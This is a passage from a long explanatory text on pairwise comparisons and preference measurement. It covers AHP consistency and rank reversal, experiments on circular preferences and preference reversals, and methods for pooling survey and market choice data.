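Rearranging the ratios of weights shows that if the first item's lead over the third is larger than the second's lead over the fourth, then the first's lead over the second must also be larger than the third's lead over the fourth. She said the opposite, putting the first's lead over the second at 2 and the third's lead over the fourth at 3. Yet her consistency ratio is 0.03, lower than the ratio for the four holidays, so we can't use the ratio to determine whether a faithful scale exists.

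Tu and colleagues conclude that order violations occur either because no scale can preserve the order of the judgments or because the method fails to find one that does. They propose a method that first minimises the number of violations and then fits the sizes of the judgments as closely as it can.

For the four holidays, Bana e Costa and Vansnick's weights keep the order of the judgments but fit the numbers less closely than the geometric mean does, with a total squared error in the logarithms of about 0.66 rather than 0.48. Saaty had already noted in 1977 that weights from an inconsistent matrix may not preserve the order of the ratios, because each weight depends on the whole matrix. If we think the judgments contain errors, we should expect good weights to correct some of them, even if that changes the order. This argument is weaker when the person is sure which gap is larger but only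 guessing at the numbers.

### Failures of the eigenvector method

For the four holidays, asking how many times worse each item is, instead of how many times better, barely changed the eigenvector weights, but Csató shows that it can change the order. In one matrix of five items, the two questions give opposite rankings from best to worst, even though the matrix passes with a consistency ratio of 0.078. The items are nearly tied, with all weights between 0.19 and 0.21, so the reversal is less serious than it looks.

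In another of Csató's examples, the matrix passes the consistency test, with a ratio just under 0.1, but the winner still depends on how the question is worded. The eigenvector method gives the fifth item a weight of 0.38 and the second 0.33 for the original question, and swaps those weights when the question is reversed. The geometric mean puts the fifth item about 5% ahead with either wording. Csató also compared the methods on 18 million simulated matrices and found that, when inconsistency is low, the geometric mean weights lie almost exactly midway between the two sets of eigenvector weights.

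The eigenvector method can also rank an item lower after a judgment changes in its favour. *On the monotonicity of the eigenvector method* (Csató and Petróczy, 2020) gives an example with six items in which the first is slightly ahead of the fifth. When the judgment of the first item against the second rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the fifth overtakes the first, although no judgment about the fifth has changed. This happens partly because the fifth item is judged four times as good as the first, so raising the first item's weight also tends to raise the fifth's. In the same example, the first item's share of the total weight falls at first as the judgment in its favour rises.

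The geometric mean method can't do either of these things. Raising the judgment of one item against another increases the product of the first item's row, reduces the product of the second item's row, and leaves the other rows unchanged.

To measure how common the problem is, Csató and Petróczy generated random matrices and raised one judgment at a time by one step on Saaty's scale. In about 0.5% of matrices with five items and 1% of those with ten, at least one such change lowered the rank of the item it favoured. They found no failures in any of the 24 million possible matrices with four items, and no such loss of rank in larger ones that were nearly consistent. This failure is a reason to prefer the geometric mean, but it is unlikely to affect someone whose matrix passes the 0.1 test. The test gives no such protection against a change of winner when the question is reversed.

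### Adding an option

In 1983 Valerie Belton and Tony Gear drew attention to a problem that can arise even when every judgment is consistent. Suppose a traveller cares equally about food and beaches. Holiday B is four times as good as A for food, while A is three times as good as B for beaches. The AHP makes the weights on each criterion sum to 1 and then averages them. The table shows the result before and after a travel agent offers a third holiday, C, which is identical to B:

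| | Food | Beach | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A, before** | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.475 |
| **B, before** | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.525 |
| **A, after** | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| **B, after** | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| **C, after** | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

At first B ranks above A. Adding a copy of B puts A first, even though the traveller's opinion of A and B has not changed. The copy is strong on food, so it takes a large share of the food weights and leaves less for the other options. It takes a smaller share of the beach weights, where A is strong. All the matrices have a consistency ratio of 0, so no inconsistency index can detect the problem.

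R. W. Saaty defends such reversals by distinguishing relative from absolute measurement. In relative measurement, an item's priority depends on how many other items there are and how good they are, so adding an item can properly change the order. Someone who doesn't want new options to affect the old ones should use absolute measurement, a kind of scoring in which an item's priority doesn't depend on the other items.

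This is a reasonable defence for some preferences. A traveller who wants an unusual holiday may like B less once other people can book the same thing. But the method reverses the order whether or not she cares about that. If she only wants good food and a good beach, the reversal comes from the rescaling rather than her preferences.

One remedy is to give the best holiday on each criterion a score of 1 and measure the others against it. B then scores 1 for food and 0.33 for beaches, A scores 0.25 and 1, and adding copies doesn't change these scores. But a new holiday with food twice as good as B's would halve the food scores of both A and B, which would again put A ahead of B. To prevent such reversals, the traveller has to say how much improvement in beaches a given improvement in food is worth, and keep to that rate when the options change.

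Removing an item can also change the results when there is only one criterion, but for a different reason. When Saaty removed the Soviet Union from the wealth comparison, the ratio of the United States' weight to Japan's fell from 3.5 to 2.7, because the judgments about the Soviet Union had provided indirect evidence about the other two countries. If the judgments are consistent, this indirect evidence agrees with the direct judgments, so removing an item can't change the ratios between the remaining weights.

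### Should people revise their judgments until they pass?

R. W. Saaty says that judgments often need re-examination if the consistency ratio is well above 0.10. The best argument for this is that people make mistakes, and someone who entered 5 instead of 1/5 would want to know. Tu and colleagues cite simulations by Paul Kazibudzki in which high inconsistency could lead to choosing the wrong option. They also recommend discussing the judgments with the person who made them when no faithful scale exists.

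However, a lower consistency ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the weights are more accurate, as Saaty warned in 1977. The help page for Comparion, a program for the AHP, compares the ratio to body temperature, because a high fever shows that something is wrong but a normal temperature doesn't prove that someone is healthy. In this comparison, a high fever is a ratio of about 40% or 50%, far above the usual limit. The cycle in which each item is twice as good as the next has a ratio of 48%.

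Software can also make a matrix pass without any new information from the person. Suppose a program moves the logarithm of every judgment part of the way towards the value implied by the geometric mean weights. This shrinks the circulating part and leaves the utility part unchanged, so the ratio falls but the weights stay the same. In the cycle, replacing each 2 with 1.2 would lower the ratio from 0.48 to 0.03, but the judgments would still form a cycle.

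Changing only a few judgments can have a larger effect on the weights. *Completions of pairwise comparison data that minimize the triad measure of inconsistency* (Furtado and Johnson, 2025) develops a method that can reduce inconsistency this way. For the nine holidays with one judgment eight times too high, correcting that judgment makes sense because the others all imply the same value for it. But in the cycle, changing "C is twice as good as A" to "A is four times as good as C" makes the matrix consistent and puts A first, while changing one of the other two judgments instead would put B or C first. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer any of these three changes, so a program that made one would be choosing the top option for the person.

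When the ratio is high, it therefore seems best to show people the judgments that clash and ask whether they meant them, without requiring a particular score. A person who knows she must score below 0.1 may change an honest answer just to finish the questionnaire. If she stands by her answers, the researcher can report a range of weights instead of a single set. Csató recommends this, with a wider range for more inconsistent judgments.

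## Experiments on whether circular choices are mistakes

Whether someone should revise a circular set of choices depends on how it arose. They may have a stable order of preference but have made a mistake in one comparison. They may really prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Or their preferences may depend on how a researcher asks about them, so that different questions produce different orders.

Most of the people who compared Osborne and Rubinstein's nine holiday packages gave intransitive answers, but they saw each pair only once. One round of answers can't show whether those answers were mistakes, so experimenters ask the same questions repeatedly.

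### What repetition should show

Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, but picks the wrong city in 10% of her comparisons. She will produce a cycle in about 9% of rounds, usually by choosing Amsterdam over Cardiff. If she then repeats the three comparisons, the same cycle has only about a 7% chance of recurring. Over many rounds she will choose the city she prefers in each pair about 90% of the time, so her majority choices will reveal her true order.

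A traveller whose preference really is circular, and who makes mistakes just as often, will produce the same cycle in 73% of rounds. If her preference instead depends on the question, her answers should be stable while the question stays the same, but change when the researcher asks for, say, prices instead of choices.

Changing tastes complicate this. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who lets his advisor choose between two meeting places at a time. She always picks the one closer to where she is teaching that day:

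| | Closest | Second | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monday** | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| **Wednesday** | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| **Friday** | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

Over the year, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, although she never makes a mistake and has a transitive preference every day.

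Changing tastes can't produce every pattern. On any one day at most two of those three preferences can hold, because all three together would be a cycle. The three percentages therefore can't add up to more than 200%, a condition called the triangle inequality. The first advisor's percentages add up to exactly 200%. A second advisor in the example makes the same three choices 90%, 90% and 30% of the time, for a total of 210%, which no mixture of orders can explain.

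Even the second advisor may not have a circular preference. He could always rank the alumni centre first and the coffee shop last, but make more mistakes on that pair than on the others. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses a similar example to show that a person with one fixed order can violate the triangle inequality. The test can also miss a circular preference. Someone who has one but makes mistakes a third of the time scores 200% and passes.

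### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky designed five gambles that he expected some people to choose between in circles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| **b** | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| **c** | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| **d** | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| **e** | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances of winning as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to judge. He expected some people to ignore the difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize. The difference in chance between a and e is obvious, so the same people would take e. They would prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

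Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test, and Tversky invited back the eight whose choices fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions they chose from each pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their answers. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and Tversky calculated that five of them had cycles too large to attribute to chance.

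Random slips would have produced cycles in both directions, but all of these ran in the direction Tversky predicted. One student said he chose the higher prize when two gambles were close together and the better chance of winning when they were far apart. When Tversky asked whether this might make his choices intransitive, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky again selected the students who seemed likely to choose in circles, 15 out of 36. About 31% of their triads were intransitive, compared with the 20% he would have expected from transitive people who make errors. One student who saw his own cycles said he must have made a mistake somewhere, but when Tversky explained the rule that would produce them, the student called it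 a reasonable way to choose.

That student's cycles were probably not accidental, but he did not want to defend them. People can follow a rule they approve of without noticing that it produces circular choices.

### Could changing tastes explain the cycles?

In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in Tversky's statistical test. With a corrected test, only one of the eight students had a significant cycle in his majority choices. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) uses more accurate methods and finds significant cycles for three students.

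Regenwetter and colleagues object to the test because changing tastes can also produce majority cycles. They instead checked whether some mixture of rankings could have generated each student's choices. Six of the eight students violated a triangle inequality, but only one violation clearly exceeded what chance would allow, and another was borderline. They also examined 107 datasets that pooled many people's choices and found only four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce.

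They then ran a new experiment with 18 students not selected for a tendency to choose in circles. The students chose 20 times from each pair in three sets of gambles. One set updated Tversky's prizes for inflation, another gave every gamble the same average payout, and the third offered prizes like coffees and film rentals. Only one student significantly violated the triangle inequalities, and did so in both sets with cash prizes.

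Both failures in the 54 tests came from the same student, who was probably a real exception. Two failures are no more than we would expect by chance, but both were significant at the 1% level. If all 18 students had been drawing from mixtures of orders, the chance that any of them would fail both cash tests so clearly would be less than 1 in 500.

Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of circular preferences. Changing tastes could explain nearly all of the choices, but people with circular preferences who make enough mistakes also pass their test, so the results don't show that changing tastes are the actual explanation. In simulations, the test detected 77% of violations, but these were random patterns of choice, and a mild cycle would be harder to detect.

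Counting cycles is not a good alternative to testing whether a mixture of orders could explain the choices. Across 20 rounds with the equal-payout gambles, the student who failed the test had 46 intransitive triads, while another who passed easily had 55. Someone who is nearly indifferent produces many cycles by chance, but a few very reliable choices can be enough to rule out every mixture of orders.

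In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) points out that this approach assumes people draw a new order for every choice. A rival approach assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed during a session and that each pair has its own error rate. Researchers can estimate that rate by asking the same question twice in one session. For example, a disagreement rate of 18% suggests an error rate of 10%, because a person who errs 10% of the time will give two different answers 18% of the time.

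Researchers still disagree about whether Tversky's pattern is common. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that recent attempts to replicate it had failed, while Ranyard and colleagues cite several studies that reproduced it. Ranyard's team reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications using models in which people weigh the difference in prize against the difference in the chance of winning. A model with circular preferences fitted best for two-thirds of the participants whose earlier choices suggested that they would choose in circles.

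Eight of Tversky's original 18 students took the main test. A circular model fitted the choices of six of them well, but a transitive model also fitted well for four of those six. That leaves two students whose choices only a circular model could explain.

### Fast cycles and slow mistakes

Response times provide evidence beyond the choices themselves. People take longer and make more mistakes when choosing between options they like almost equally, so mistaken choices tend to be slow.

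Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to test which of two options a person prefers. For every time limit, they count how often she chose A within the limit and how often she chose B. They prove that if she chose A more often than B within some limit, and never less often within any limit, she must prefer A to B. The proof holds for any pattern of errors, as long as the errors average zero and stronger preferences lead to faster choices.

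The advisor who picks the closest meeting place would not show a cycle on this test. She chooses the library over the alumni centre only on Wednesdays, when the library is closest and the alumni centre is furthest away. That choice is easy, so she should make it quickly, and the library would be ahead at short time limits even though she chooses the alumni centre more often overall.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two earlier experiments with lotteries. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the other, 30 people lay in a brain scanner and made 200 choices each. One participant in the scanner chose as follows:

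| Preferred lottery | Rejected lottery | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| 41% chance of $400 | 38% chance of $425 | 65% |
| 38% chance of $425 | 35% chance of $450 | 90% |
| 35% chance of $450 | 41% chance of $400 | 60% |

All three preferences passed the test, so they count as a real cycle. It runs opposite to the direction Tversky predicted, because this participant chose the better chance of winning when the lotteries were close and the larger prize when they were further apart. Another participant had a cycle with similar percentages, but one of the three preferences failed the test, so that cycle might have been noise.

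The test could determine every preference around only about 21% of the possible cycles in the larger experiment and 54% in the scanner. Of those cycles, an average of 19% per person in the larger experiment and 14% in the scanner were real. Everyone included in that calculation for the larger experiment had at least one real cycle, and the lowest share was about 2%. In the scanner, at least half of the people had one or more real cycles, and some had none.

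This is the best evidence that some people's preferences really are circular. It is consistent with the finding that a mixture of orders can explain most people's choices, because a mixture may fit how often people chose each option but not how quickly they chose it.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues go further and call the evidence conclusive, but their proof applies to a person's true choice frequencies, which 12 or 20 repetitions can only estimate. A fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 20 about a quarter of the time, so a preference inferred from 12 of 20 choices could be due to chance. The condition on response times makes such chance results less likely but doesn't rule them out.

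In the most common cycles, people made a series of small trades, then reversed them when they faced the whole change at once. For example, they repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much lower chance to get the money back. This resembles Tversky's explanation, in which people treat a large difference as more than the sum of the small ones.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

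People can also contradict themselves between two kinds of question. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that many people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. They later repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, gives a typical pair of bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| | Win | Lose |
|---|---|---|
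| **Safer bet** | 11/12 chance of 12 chips | 1/12 chance of 24 chips |
| **Long shot** | 2/12 chance of 79 chips | 10/12 chance of 5 chips |

Both bets gain 9 chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. But when the experimenters asked the gamblers for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% put a higher price on the long shot. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still put a higher price on the long shot. Economists and psychologists call this a preference reversal.

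In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the evidence for preference reversals. They listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier experiments, including that psychologists had run them and might have made participants behave oddly. They paid participants according to their choices, let them express indifference and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals remained. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

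A preference reversal does not always involve a circular preference. Suppose a gambler chooses the safer bet but prices it at $2 and the long shot at $4. If she values each bet exactly as much as the price she gave it, her preferences are circular, because she prefers the safer bet to the long shot, values the long shot as much as $4, prefers $4 to $2, and values $2 as much as the safer bet. But if she would rather have $4 than the long shot, she has overpriced the long shot, and her preferences need not be circular.

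In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman developed a way to tell these cases apart. Between 40% and 50% of participants' answers showed a reversal. Circular preferences accounted for 10% of the reversals, and a mismatch between choosing and pricing accounted for the other 90%. Nearly two-thirds of all reversals came from overpricing the long shot.

Slovic's explanation is that people give more weight to the size of a cash prize when they have to name a price, because both are sums of money. The share of reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a dinner or a week of free films. Reversals also happen without any risk. When the options were $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74% of choices were for the earlier payment, but 75% of people put a higher price on the later one.

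Choices and prices can therefore fill the same matrix in opposite ways. Suppose another gambler prices a safe bet at €2, a medium bet at €3 and a long shot at €6, but makes the choices below:

| | Choice | Ratio of prices |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe against medium** | Safe | 2/3 |
| **Medium against long shot** | Medium | 1/2 |
| **Safe against long shot** | Safe | 1/3 |

Her choices are transitive, and her price ratios are consistent because 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. But the safe bet ranks first in her choices and last in her prices. No inconsistency index would detect this conflict from either matrix alone. If a researcher used choices for the top two rows and prices for the bottom one, the combined data would form a cycle.

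A matrix of price ratios is consistent whatever prices a person names, so its consistency is not evidence that the prices match her preferences. Pricing also can't show whether someone's choices are really circular, because prices always put the items in an order. Anyone whose choices form a cycle will therefore name prices that contradict at least one of those choices.

Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering, instead of reporting existing ones. In one of his earlier studies, people adjusted pairs of options until the two options in each pair seemed equally good. If they had been indifferent, we would expect them to choose at random when they later had to pick one, but they did not.

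The market experiments are harder to interpret, because participants may have either worked out what they really preferred or only learned to avoid the penalties. Either way, the reversals are strong evidence that preferences depend on how a researcher asks about them, at least for unfamiliar things like bets.

### A theory of hidden preferences

Sometimes the form of the question stays the same, but a person's preference seems to change with the options. Cunningham and de Quidt imagine a manager who chooses between job applicants with either an MBA or a PhD. The manager picks the woman if the two have the same qualification, and the man if their qualifications differ:

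| Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Woman with MBA | Man with MBA |
| Man with MBA | Woman with PhD |
| Woman with PhD | Man with PhD |
| Man with PhD | Woman with MBA |

These choices form a cycle. Cunningham and de Quidt interpret them as an explicit preference for women and an implicit preference for men. The implicit preference is weak when the applicants differ only in gender and stronger when they also differ in another way. Cunningham and de Quidt use the term "dilution" for the general pattern, in which an implicit preference for an attribute has more influence when new differences between the options are added to the existing ones.

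In their model, the utility of an applicant x depends on the alternative z:

u(x, z) = v(x) + Σ xᵢ κᵢ θᵢ(x, z).

Here v(x) is the applicant's explicit value, which does not depend on the alternative. The sum is over attributes like gender and qualification. For gender, xᵢ is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and κᵢ is 1 if the manager implicitly prefers men, −1 if women, and 0 if neither. θᵢ is how strongly that implicit preference influences the comparison.

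Suppose the manager's explicit value is 3 for any woman and 0 for any man, and the implicit preference favours men. If its influence is 1 when only gender differs and 2 when qualifications differ too, the utilities are:

| | Woman | Man | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same qualification** | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Woman |
| **Different qualifications** | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 | Man |

We can also infer the direction of the hidden preference from the choices. Let s be the influence of the gender preference when qualifications are the same and d its influence when they differ. The two choices of a woman imply that the explicit values of the two women exceed those of the two men by more than 4κs in total. The two choices of a man imply that this total difference is less than 4κd, so κs must be less than κd. Dilution makes d at least as large as s, so κ must be 1, which means the hidden preference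 is for men.

The manager may also have a hidden preference for one of the qualifications, but this would not affect the result, because it would help the man in one of the mixed comparisons and hurt him by the same amount in the other. Cycles of three applicants are less informative. *Implicit Preferences Inferred from Choice* (Cunningham and de Quidt, 2016), an earlier version of the theory, shows that such a cycle reveals a hidden preference for at least one attribute but may not reveal which.

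The conclusion depends on the assumption about dilution. If extra differences weakened an implicit preference, the same four choices would reveal a hidden preference for women. Cunningham and de Quidt support the assumption by describing three kinds of manager who would satisfy it. One prefers men but follows a rule against choosing a man over an equally qualified woman. Another prefers men and wants to hide it, which is easier when a difference in qualifications can serve as an excuse. The third has an unconscious bias towards men and can correct for it only when the candidates differ in nothing but gender.

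All three managers could make the same four choices. The 2016 version suggests a way to distinguish some of them. A manager who is protecting a reputation should feel bound by earlier choices, while one with an unconscious bias should not.

The manager is hypothetical, but Cunningham and de Quidt also apply the theory to two published datasets. In Christine Exley's data on choices about giving to charity, they find implicit selfishness and implicit attitudes to risk. In Christopher DeSante's data on how people evaluated welfare applicants, they find an implicit preference for white applicants over black ones.

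DeSante's data contain evaluations instead of choices, so the test is whether the evaluation of one applicant changes with the applicant beside them. The theory predicts that the manager will set a lower wage for a man when also setting the wage of an equally qualified woman than when also setting the wage of a woman with a different qualification.

The theory does not explain Tversky's cycles. In the theory, each attribute has two values, and dilution comes from adding more attributes that differ. Tversky's gambles always differed in the same two attributes, chance and prize, and only the size of the differences changed.

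Repeating the choices would not show whether the manager has two preferences, one of them hidden, or a single circular one. Either way, the same cycle should return each time, and the manager could make every choice quickly. But the dilution theory also predicts that other irrelevant differences, such as the applicants' home towns, should help the men. If they did, a hidden preference would be more plausible than a circular preference specific to these four applicants.

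### Does removing the inconsistency help?

If inconsistent judgments are mistakes, correcting them might produce weights that people recognise as closer to their preferences. Pedro Linares tested this in 2009 with 18 graduate students who compared five compact cars, overall and on their looks. Ishizaka and Antoniades report in *Are inconsistent decision better?* that automatically removing the intransitivities did not make the weights represent the students' preferences any better.

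Ishizaka and Antoniades then ran a larger experiment with 62 people. Each person compared five ways of getting to Gatwick airport, which is a matter of preference, and the distances of five British cities from Portsmouth, which is a matter of fact. If a person's consistency ratio was above the usual limit of 10%, the researchers calculated three rankings:

- The original ranking used the person's judgments unchanged.
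- The automatic ranking used judgments that a program had adjusted to make them more consistent.
- The interactive ranking used judgments that the person had revised after the program pointed out the most inconsistent ones.

Participants then picked the ranking that best represented their view, without knowing how the researchers had produced each one. The table shows how many picked each, and how often each was closest to the true distances:

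| | Original | Automatic | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preferred for travel** | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| **Preferred for distances** | 12 | 4 | 18 |
| **Closest to the true distances** | 18 | 7 | 6 |

For travel, people showed no preference among the original, automatic and interactive rankings, although a sample of 39 could easily miss a modest preference. For distances, they rarely picked the automatic ranking, which had the largest average errors for all five cities. They picked the interactive ranking most often, but the original was most often closest to the true distances. A person's approval of a corrected ranking is therefore weak evidence that the correction made it more accurate.

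The interactive method made everyone's judgments more consistent, but it barely changed the average weights for the cities. Ishizaka and Antoniades question whether the effort is worthwhile. The original weights already average out some errors, and an automatic program may change an accurate judgment to fit a mistaken one.

Automatic correction made the weights less accurate even for distances, where every inconsistency was an error because distances can't be circular. So when correction fails, we can't tell from that whether the inconsistencies in someone's preferences are errors or are real and should be left alone.

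A better test would repeat the choices to find cycles that persist, show people their own cycles, and then repeat the choices again. If a cycle disappeared for good, the person probably regarded it as a mistake. If it returned, she either stood by it or could not help following the rule that produced it, and her explanation might show which. None of these experiments included all three steps. Tversky told people about their cycles but did not test them again, while Ishizaka and Antoniades let people revise their answers without first checking that the inconsistencies would persist.

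## Combining stated and revealed comparisons

People's answers can also contradict what they do. Analysts often combine the two kinds of evidence anyway, because each supplies something the other lacks.

Real choices establish the level of demand, since they show how many people actually buy something. Surveys can separate the effects of attributes that always go together in markets, such as long journeys and high fares, and can cover products that don't exist yet.

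The standard way to combine stated and revealed comparisons comes from transport research. Morikawa proposed it in a 1989 doctoral thesis, *Incorporating stated preference data in travel demand analysis*, and developed it in a 1990 paper with Moshe Ben-Akiva.

### One set of utilities, two sizes of error

The model assumes that a person has the same utilities in a survey as in real life, but that the random errors in her choices may differ in size. If we measure utility in units of the error in real choices, those choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. In the survey, the probability that she chooses i over j is

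1/(1 + e^−μ(uᵢ − uⱼ)).

Here μ is the size of the error in real choices divided by the size of the error in survey choices, so it is below 1 if the survey choices are noisier. The analyst estimates the utilities and μ together by maximum likelihood, using all the real and survey choices.

Without μ, the same utilities could look like different ones. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, warned that many market researchers overlooked this. Suppose people choose as follows:

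| | Real choices | Survey choices |
|---|---|---|
| **Coffee over tea** | 88% | 73% |
| **Tea over cocoa** | 73% | 62% |

Fitted separately, the real choices give utility gaps of 2 and 1, and the survey choices give gaps of 1 and 0.5. Multiplying the real gaps by a μ of 0.5 gives the survey gaps. If 73% had also chosen tea over cocoa in the survey, the two survey gaps would have been equal, and no μ could have made them match the real ones. With only one pair of drinks, some μ would nearly always fit, so we couldn't tell whether the utilities were the same.

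Haghani and colleagues report that survey data typically have the least noise and records of everyday behaviour the most. Everyday choices depend on many things the analyst can't see. Buckell and Hess (2019), in *Stubbing out hypothetical bias*, add that a questionnaire presents a few attributes in isolation, so people may react to them more strongly than they would in a shop. An uncorrected survey would then exaggerate the effect of a price rise.

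To test whether the utilities really are shared, the analyst fits the model to each source separately and then to both together. The separate models always fit at least as well, because they have more freedom. The test statistic is

2 × (ln L(real) + ln L(survey) − ln L(pooled)),

where each L is the probability of the choices under the fitted model. A large value means that sharing the utilities makes the fit worse than chance would explain. If only some attributes cause the problem, the usual advice is to give those a separate weight in each source and share the rest.

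### Pooling ratio judgments

We can combine ratio judgments in a similar way. Suppose a shopper's survey answers imply that coffee A is worth 4 times as much to her as coffee B, while her purchases imply a ratio of 2. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is 0.4 for the survey and 0.2 for the purchases.

The precision of each estimate is 1 divided by its squared error, which is 6.25 for the survey and 25 for the purchases. The purchases therefore get 80% of the weight:

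0.2 × ln 4 + 0.8 × ln 2 = 0.83,

which is the logarithm of 2.3. If the sources differ only by noise, 2.3 is the best estimate. Its logarithm has a standard error of 0.18, smaller than that of either source alone. Noise is a plausible explanation here, because errors of this size would produce a disagreement at least this large about 12% of the time.

Now suppose that A is organic and she reports twice its real value to her whenever she answers a survey. The true ratio is 2, so her purchases gave the right ratio and pooling made the estimate worse. Asking her more questions would make it worse still. If they reduced the survey's error to 0.1, the pooled ratio would rise to 3.5. But chance would then produce such a large disagreement between the survey and her purchases only about once in 500 times, so a test would probably reveal the problem.

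Purchases can be biased too. If the shop often runs out of A, she will buy less of it than she wants, and including the survey may bring the estimate closer to her true preferences.

Bias about one item can also spread to comparisons between others. Suppose the survey includes coffee C, which no shop sells yet, and each survey judgment has an error of 0.4. The table shows the weights from least squares on the logarithms, with each judgment weighted by its precision:

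| Ratio | True | Survey | Purchases | Pooled | Pooled, with a bias term for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A to B** | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 2 |
| **B to C** | 3 | 3 | – | 3.9 | 3 |
| **A to C** | 6 | 12 | – | 9.3 | 6 |

The survey's ratio of 3 for B to C was correct, but pooling raises it to 3.9. The purchases lower the ratio of A to B, so the ratio of A to C can stay near the survey's 12 only if the ratio of B to C rises.

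The estimates in the last column allow for the survey misstating A's value by some constant factor, and they match the true ratios. But we can't tell from the data that A is the one misstated. If we assumed instead that the survey understates B, the model would fit just as well, but we would conclude that B is 6 times as good as C. We need some other reason to think that people exaggerate the value of organic coffee.

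### Forecasting train passengers

In *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada applied the joint model to travel between two districts in Japan. Four of the 26 daily trains had high-grade carriages, which cost no extra and were always full. The rail operator wanted to know how many bus and car passengers would switch to rail if it upgraded more trains.

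The researchers combined 255 real choices among rail, bus and car with 434 survey choices by bus and car passengers, who said what they would do if the trains were better or faster. They estimated how much business travellers would pay to save an hour of travel:

| Data | Value of an hour |
|---|---|
| **Real choices** | 1,500 yen |
| **Survey choices** | 400 yen |
| **Pooled** | 560 yen |

The pooled value is much closer to the survey's, perhaps because the survey supplied most of the choices. None of the three values is reliable, because the effect of travel time on business travellers was never statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate of μ was 1.33, which suggests slightly less noise in the survey, but it was not significantly different from 1.

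Morikawa and colleagues do not report a test of whether the two sources shared the same utilities, but we can calculate one from their results. The log-likelihoods were −149.3 for the real choices, −271.2 for the survey and −427.6 for the pooled model, which gives a test statistic of 14.3. This exceeds the usual limit of 7.8 for this model, so the test rejects shared utilities. It rejects too easily here because it treats several answers from the same person as independent, but the pooled value of time still looks like a compromise between sources that disagree.

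The survey was more useful for evaluating the upgrade. The model predicted that increasing high-grade trains to 13 a day would raise rail's share of trips from 73.5% to 77.4%, adding about 289,000 rail trips a year. Making the trains 10% faster would add only about 12,000 trips a year, although that figure depends on the doubtful estimate for travel time.

Bus and car passengers' answers implied a different baseline preference for rail than the real choices did. The researchers therefore estimated a separate baseline for each source and used the one from the real choices in their forecasts. With that baseline, the model automatically reproduces current market shares, so its close match to them is no evidence that the forecast for new trains is right.

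### Correcting a survey with market totals

An analyst who has no records of individual choices can still use market totals to correct a survey. Buckell and Hess applied two such corrections to a survey of American smokers and recent quitters.

One correction changes the baseline utility of each product. Suppose a survey model predicts that 60% of people will choose coffee and 40% tea, but the real shares are 45% and 55%. Adding ln(45/60) to the utility of coffee and ln(55/40) to that of tea reproduces the real shares. The other correction scales all the utility differences. If the survey model predicts that a 10% price rise would cut sales by 20%, but sales records show a cut of 10%, the analyst roughly halves the differences and checks the prediction again. Each correction alters the result of the other, so the analyst alternates between them until the model matches both the real shares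 and the real response to price.

Both corrections keep the survey's estimates of how much one attribute matters relative to another, which transport researchers generally trust more than its absolute predictions. Buckell and Hess found that both correcting the model and the choice of correction method changed forecasts substantially. Two analysts with the same survey could therefore make quite different forecasts about the same tobacco policy.

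### When both sources are wrong

The test for shared utilities checks whether the sources agree, not whether they are right. Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018) studied this in *Pooling stated and revealed preference data in the presence of RP endogeneity*, using simulated choices for which they knew the true values.

Their main concern was that real prices often reflect qualities missing from the data. For example, stylish cars cost more and still sell well. If the analyst has no measure of style, buyers will seem less sensitive to price than they are, and the model will overestimate how much they would pay for other features. If people also overstate their willingness to pay in the survey, the two sources can be wrong in the same way and pass the test. If people understate it, pooling the data may partly cancel the two errors, even though the test may reject pooling.

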